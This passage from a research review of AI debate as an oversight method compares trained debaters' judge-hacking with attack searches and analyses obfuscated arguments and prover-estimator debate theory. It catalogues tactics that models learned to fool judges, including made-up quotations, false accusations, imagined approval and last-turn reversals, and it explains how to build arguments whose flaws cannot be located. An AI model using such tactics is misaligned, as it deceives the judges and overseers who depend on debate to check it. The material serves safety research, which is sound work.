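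| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which reasons before each of eight votes | Qwen3.6-35B, which gives a one-word verdict |
| Questions | Contest mathematics, of which the policy first solves just under 67% | Programming, puzzles and formal proofs, of which the debater solves 5% to 60% |
| Optimization | A long run that changes all the weights | Choosing the best of up to 20 answers |

The most important difference is probably the amount of optimization, since only a long training run gives the proposer time to learn what a fixed critic misses.

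The untrained critic's strength may also matter, as it did for Elasky and colleagues. In the best-of-n study, Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger model, so its critiques could be useful from the start. In the Gemini runs, the policy was initially slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems, and it often conceded in its critiques. The judge would have learned little from a critic frozen at that level. This explanation is only a guess, because Kenton and colleagues say that they called their frozen critics through an API but don't say which models they were.

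An experiment that trains a proposer against a strong frozen critic and measures accuracy throughout could settle much of this. If both explanations are right, the frozen critic should help early in training and then stop helping. For now, the long training runs are the better guide to what developers should expect, but they were preliminary, and Kenton and colleagues report no numbers for them.

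### When training hardly changes the debaters

Debate training can also fail before the debaters learn to exploit anything. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate, the revised protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to mitigate obfuscated arguments. A prover claims that an answer is correct and breaks that claim into smaller ones. An estimator estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one to break down further, ideally one where the estimator is badly wrong. When the claims are simple enough, a trusted model checks the last one.

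Guan and Hou used questions about long stories, with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as the debaters and much stronger commercial models as the final checker. They trained the estimator at every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the checker's verdicts. They trained the prover only at every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Training had little effect. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's divergence from its starting policy stayed almost flat. Larger models did no better, with rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

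Guan and Hou say in their abstract that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, some of which exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Their measurements don't support the claim about exploitation. The prover's policy barely changed, so it can't have learned much of a strategy, and Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved in much the same way.

The paper attributes the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The prover was updated once every five iterations, so it received only 20 updates in 100 iterations. The 8-billion-weight model took four days to complete 120 iterations, or 24 updates. The checker's verdicts were also noisy and only weakly related to whether the claims were correct. The result is good evidence that a protocol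 that is sound on paper can be hard to train in practice, but it provides almost no evidence about which exploits a successful run would find.

### How the learned tactics compare with attacks

The table collects the dubious tactics that models learned in the three experiments where training had a clear effect.

| Tactic | Who learned it | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined approval from the judge or an opponent | Proposer without a critic | Kenton and colleagues |
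| Unjustified shortcuts, or declaring the problem flawed | Proposer, with or without a critic | Kenton and colleagues |
| Very long critiques | Critic without a length limit | Kenton and colleagues |
| Quibbles about a problem's wording | Critic | Kenton and colleagues |
| Made-up quotations and false accusations of misreading | Critic facing a weakened judge | Kenton and colleagues |
| Bold type, capitals and demands for a verdict | Critic, and proposer in its rebuttal | Kenton and colleagues |
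| Harsh claims that a correct solution is incomplete | Critic | MATH debates |
| Early agreement followed by a last-turn reversal | Critic in long debates | MATH debates |
| The same quotations repeated in both speeches | Consultant | Arnesen and colleagues |

All of these tactics use readable language rather than the improbable strings that gradient attacks produce, as we would expect given the limits on exploration.

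Attack research also covers readable attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone places text in a document to influence the model that reads it. The imagined approvals are close to this. People write such attacks by hand, but here training produced one without any examples. A developer who had tested the judge only with gradient attacks would have missed it, but adding human-written attacks to the tests might well have prepared them for it.

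The tactics were also general. The proposer's imagined reviews appeared in nearly all its answers, whatever the problem. But when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy without a critic gained reward faster on those problems but, after an early stage, more slowly on new ones. Each problem comes up more often in a smaller set, so training can apparently find more tactics that work only on particular questions. This makes training somewhat more like an attack on a single input.

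A tactic that works on every question may still fail on another judge. The consultants' tricks transferred poorly from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, so testing a trained debater against a second judge could reveal some exploits. This test would be less useful for finding exploits that work on many judges, such as long or emphatic critiques.

Training found these exploits quickly and without needing the judge's gradients. The MATH critic had an advantage after tens of thousands of debates, which a small research budget can cover. The attack results were therefore a fair indication of how quickly debaters could learn exploits, although they poorly represented the exploits themselves.

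They also mostly looked at the wrong player, since six of the nine tactics in the table belong at least partly to critics. A search for wrong answers that the judge will accept could not have found any of the tactics that made the judge reject correct solutions. A search that changes one output at a time could not have found the last-turn reversal either, because the early agreement is useful only as preparation for the later attack. Before training, it would make sense to search for critiques that turn the judge against correct solutions, using whole debates and the turn order of the actual run.

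None of these studies ran an attack search on its own judge beforehand, so they allow a comparison of the kinds of exploit found, but not a test of whether a search predicts what debaters learn. The list is also biased towards tactics that people notice, such as capital letters and fake verdicts. A slightly misleading step in an otherwise normal solution is easier to miss, and most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* were of that kind. Kenton and colleagues relied on a partly automated reading of transcripts and say they don't fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents.

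### Whether obfuscated arguments have emerged

No study of trained debaters has reported an obfuscated argument of the kind Barnes and Christiano described. In the published accounts, debaters win with bluffs, shortcuts and tone, and a capable reader could point out what is wrong with each. The secretary problem is typical, since one sentence about letter 9 can refute the answer.

This absence of obfuscation is weak evidence, because the experiments gave debaters little opportunity to learn it. Obfuscated arguments need many steps, and critics limited to 150 words can't build one. The proposers could write longer solutions, but they had easier ways to win. Guan and Hou tested the protocol designed for this problem, but they used shallow debates, did not measure obfuscation and recommend testing for it only once training is stable. Arnesen and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility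 that stronger models will learn to confuse the judge this way.

The usual measurements would not reveal obfuscation either. When a judge accepts a wrong solution, the accuracy figures are the same whether the critic missed the error, found it but failed to persuade the judge, or recognized that the answer was wrong but couldn't locate the mistake. Only the third case is obfuscation. The critic that learned to recognize wrong solutions but struggled to convince the judge could have been in the second case or the third. To tell them apart, researchers would have to prompt the critic to locate the error and compare its answer with the actual error.

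## Whether fooling a judge resembles an obfuscated argument

An attack search looks for outputs that a judge gets wrong. An obfuscated argument can defeat a judge that makes no mistakes about anything it checks, so even a perfect attack search could miss it. This is a problem for the last premise of the inference from attack results, which is that the failures that attacks find are the dangerous kind.

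### Two ways for a false answer to win

In the secretary problem, the judge overlooked an unjustified assumption that a more careful judge would have caught and a critic could have pointed out. Suppose instead that a proposer defends a false conclusion with 1,000 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. A judge that has time to check 20 claims, and checks them without error, will find the false one 2% of the time. Ten times as much time would raise that to 20%, but checking each claim more carefully wouldn't help.

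| | Judge exploit | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who errs? | The judge, on something it has read | The judge may be right about every claim it checks |
| Who could expose it? | An opponent who sees the flaw, or a better judge | Neither debater |
| Does a stronger judge help? | Usually | Only if it can check far more claims, or answer the question without the debate |
| What must a search compute? | The judge's score for each candidate | Whether the steps look sound, and whether any comparable opponent could find the flaw |

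An attacker can check whether an exploit has worked by running the judge once. A search for obfuscated arguments would also need a capable critic to look for the flaw in each candidate argument, and even if that critic failed, a slightly better one might find it.

A judge that rejected every long argument would avoid obfuscated ones but would also reject sound ones. Barnes and Christiano drew partial diagrams of two honest physics arguments, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about a single claim was whether it was nearly certain or 96% likely. This small difference matters because 30 independent claims that are each 96% likely have only a 29% chance of all being true. Barnes and Christiano estimated that a judge would often need to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater, and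 thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

### What attack results get wrong in each direction

Attack results overstate the danger when they count failures that debate or ordinary engineering would fix. If an opponent can point out an exploit, using it may not help a debater win, and developers can retrain the judge to reject it or use a better judge. In debates with a single critique, Kenton and colleagues found that their standard judge's verdicts tracked the truth much more reliably than their weakened judge's. These remedies don't work on an obfuscated argument, because nobody can locate its flaw.

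Most attack searches make small changes to a short text and check the resulting score. They don't test whether a capable debater could build a long argument in a specialised field and defend it against an equally capable opponent. Human debaters did both in the physics experiments, without gradients and in few tries.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and that the claim implies the answer, then defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

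For this method, the debater needs to know its subject well enough to pick claims it is unsure about, but it doesn't need to know the judge's weaknesses. A capable language model might have that knowledge of the subject, while a gradient search over tokens does not. Private reasoning would also help the model, because it could draft several versions of an argument and drop any claim it could see was false. An opponent with the same weights would then tend to have trouble with the remaining claims. In a debate with several turns, the debater could also extend the argument wherever the opponent challenged it.

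Co-training might even favor obfuscated arguments. As the critic learns to expose exploits, those exploits stop earning reward, but arguments with flaws the critic can't find can still earn it. When the proposer can't answer a question correctly, such arguments might become its best option. This is speculation, since trained debaters have so far won with much simpler tactics.

The human evidence also has limits. Barnes and Christiano were less sure that obfuscation was useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can also be evasive or ambiguous. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes added, in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and might have done better with arguments built on independent lines of evidence.

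### Why factoring hides an error so well

Obfuscated arguments are more worrying the more subjects allow them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post on the theory of debate, analyses the factoring example by letting debaters answer "I don't know" to some questions. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and showing a person that any one step is right takes another 1,000 steps. Writing everything out would take a million steps, while a debate in which Alice expands only the step that Bob disputes would take 2,000. But if Bob's honest answer about every step is "I don't know", he can't tell which one to dispute. Alice would have to expand them all, and the debate would save no steps. Factoring puts Bob in this position because the fast test that shows a number isn't prime gives no hint about what its factors are.

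A commenter on the post doubted that many subjects are like this. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many claims. The commenter thought this happens to be easy with primes but may often be hard, perhaps in ways a judge could recognise. A little knowledge helps Bob a lot. Suppose Alice's argument splits in two ten times, ending in 1,024 claims, one of them false. At each split, Bob picks the half he thinks contains the error.

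| Bob's chance of picking the right half | Chance of reaching the false claim | Debates needed for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | About 3,070 |
| 80% | 11% | 27 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |

If Bob has even a rough sense of which half looks suspicious, repeating the debate a few dozen times will usually expose the error. Alice therefore needs a subject where Bob's guesses are close to random at nearly every split. The same commenter suspected it is hard to construct a lie that doesn't soon contradict itself, even in difficult cases like translation learned from text in only one language.

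One reply was that weaker forms of obfuscation are probably common. If the task is to find the best available plan, Alice can offer her best plan so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can usually find a better plan by spending more effort. In the factoring case, however, extra effort doesn't help him until he finds a factor. The reply suggested that, to rule out strong obfuscation, theorists would have to show that such a wide gap between finding nothing and finding the answer occurs only in problems with extra structure that a protocol can exploit.

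The post proposes one way to exploit such structure. Bob picks two primes, gives their product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, and asks which ranges contain the factors. If the copy claims to know and is wrong, Bob can prove the error because he chose the factors. If it admits that it doesn't know, that casts doubt on Alice's confidence about the original number.

This works only if Bob can make up questions that he knows the answers to and that look just like the real ones. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. If the question is which input produces a particular output, Bob may be unable to make up even one example along with its answer. Also, a copy of Alice saying "I don't know" counts against her only if the two questions are equally hard, and the researchers did not know how to formalise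 that condition.

Barnes also came to doubt how general the problem is. In the 2025 discussion, Barnes called it "definitely plausible" that the method for constructing obfuscated arguments fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Nobody has settled this. Attack results don't help, because they measure how easily a judge accepts false arguments, which is weak evidence of where two experts would look for an error.

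### How prover-estimator debate deals with hidden errors

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Guan and Hou tried to train, the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the answer of Alice, the prover, and then for the smaller claims in each round, including how those claims depend on one another. Before Alice breaks down a claim, she says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.

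Brown-Cohen and colleagues reward Alice in each round for catching Bob in an inconsistency:

reward = stake × direction × (probability implied by Bob's new estimates − his earlier probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". In the last round, the judge's ruling on the remaining claim replaces the implied probability. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

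Suppose Alice claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. She only has to check for factors up to its square root, so exactly one of the two primes is among the numbers she must cover. She splits these numbers into ten ranges. Bob doesn't need to know where the factor is, and he gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. This is consistent with his earlier statement that the number isn't prime, so Alice earns nothing. She picks a range and splits it into ten, and Bob gives each part a 1% chance. After another split he says 0.1%, and we can suppose the judge can now check the range. If Alice says that 0.1% is too high, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of exactly zero.

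The protocol also has to protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. Suppose she gives a correct proof with ten steps, all of them necessary. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong but he can't tell which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being right. This implies that the proof certainly fails, which is completely wrong. But his estimate for each step is off by only ten percentage points, so Alice can't point to a large error.

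Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of being changed from its true value, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The ten-step proof has ρ = 10. If the conclusion is instead that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, Bob has to overturn a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, to reverse it. If he spreads his doubt evenly over the favorable studies, his probability for each has to be off by 25 percentage points, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are.

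### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice who can answer every claim in a stable argument with d rounds earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy that Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward over all questions to:

(share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η

Bob can make η as small as he likes by computing more. If Alice is right only 70% of the time, she earns about 70% of what an honest Alice would. This second part doesn't need stability, so an obfuscated argument gains Alice nothing even if it is extremely fragile. A sound but fragile argument may also earn her nothing, in which case the protocol fails to reward a correct answer.

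Barnes therefore thinks that the protocol leaves the original examples of obfuscated arguments unsolved. It was always possible to be safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was telling obfuscated arguments from sound ones. The theorem helps least when an argument needs every step to be right, as most mathematical proofs do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for the rest. This weakness also limits what we can learn from experiments with competition mathematics, which supply most of the evidence on trained debaters.

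The rewards can also be very small. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4,096, and a useful training signal takes on the order of 1,000 debates. With ρ = 10, it takes on the order of 100,000, about twice as many as in the small research run described earlier. Bob's computation also grows roughly in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten claims and a billion billion for twenty, so Bob's computation stays comparable, as promised, only when q is small.

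### A protocol that checks claims at random

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), doesn't use Bob's probabilities. Alice marks each supporting claim true or false, and Bob calculates her argument's fragility, ρ, from its structure. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a supporting claim at random, favoring those that matter most, and the debate continues with that claim. If Alice's main claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking another false one. Over d rounds, the chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ^d.

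The table gives the results for two rounds if both have the same structure and the limit allows it.

| Argument | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, and a majority decides | About 3.9 | 1 in 15 | 44 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and a majority decides | 50 | 1 in 2,500 | About 7,500 |
| All 99 steps must be right | 99 | 1 in 9,801 | About 29,400 |

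Li and colleagues improve on the earlier guarantee in two ways. First, honesty is the best strategy on each question, not just on average. Second, the honest Bob can use the same strategy whatever Alice does, whereas in prover-estimator debate his best reply depends on her strategy.

They also proved that no protocol of this general kind can do much better if it treats the judge as a black box that only answers questions. When every way of breaking down a claim is fragile, finding an error takes on the order of ρ^d judgments. The proof assumes that every judgment is correct, so a more accurate judge can't lower this limit.

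### Which adversary the theory has in mind

The theorems don't depend on how Alice found her dishonest strategy. In prover-estimator debate, she can use any strategy within her computing limits, and Bob gets somewhat more computation than she does. Li and colleagues don't limit her computation at all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't either in their earlier work on doubly-efficient debate, but there Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, and that argument may be far too long. All of these adversaries are stronger than any particular attacker or trained model.

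A gradient search would gain little from that freedom, because it usually targets the judge, whose final ruling the theory assumes is right. Attack results therefore test that assumption. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if people always rate gloomy claims as improbable. Alice writes the smaller claims and chooses which one to pursue, so she could steer the debate towards claims affected by this bias. Irving agreed that systematic errors are a big problem and can undermine debate before training begins. Buhl and colleagues likewise list good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements for their safety case.

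Trained debaters are closer to the theory's adversary because they can use knowledge of the subject, choose how to break down a claim, and adapt to what an opponent fails to notice. But training produces one strategy at a time and may never reach the most effective dishonest ones. If an honest Bob can beat every strategy in the class, he can beat whichever one training produces.

Training also has to produce that Bob. The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs his strategy by gradient descent, but each step uses the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure, so the proof shows only that a good Bob exists. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. Guan and Hou's results suggest that this may not be enough to make training work, though their experiment was small.

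Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving expects this to hold if the two are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or her context, but not if Alice is much stronger or very different. Reasoning that Bob can't read would therefore weaken the case for the protocol, while giving both debaters the same weights would strengthen it, even though they would then share blind spots. Bob can cope with a shared blind spot as long as his probabilities reflect his uncertainty. KataGo's did not, since its estimated chance of winning stayed high until shortly before it lost.

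To test for obfuscation directly, researchers need questions where they know the location of the error and the debaters don't. They could multiply two primes, keep the factors secret, and see whether a trained proposer hides the error in a list of ranges and what probabilities the estimator gives. Factoring may be too easy to recognise, so they would also need less obvious examples from fields such as physics or programming. Irving said in 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute hoped to build such datasets, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.
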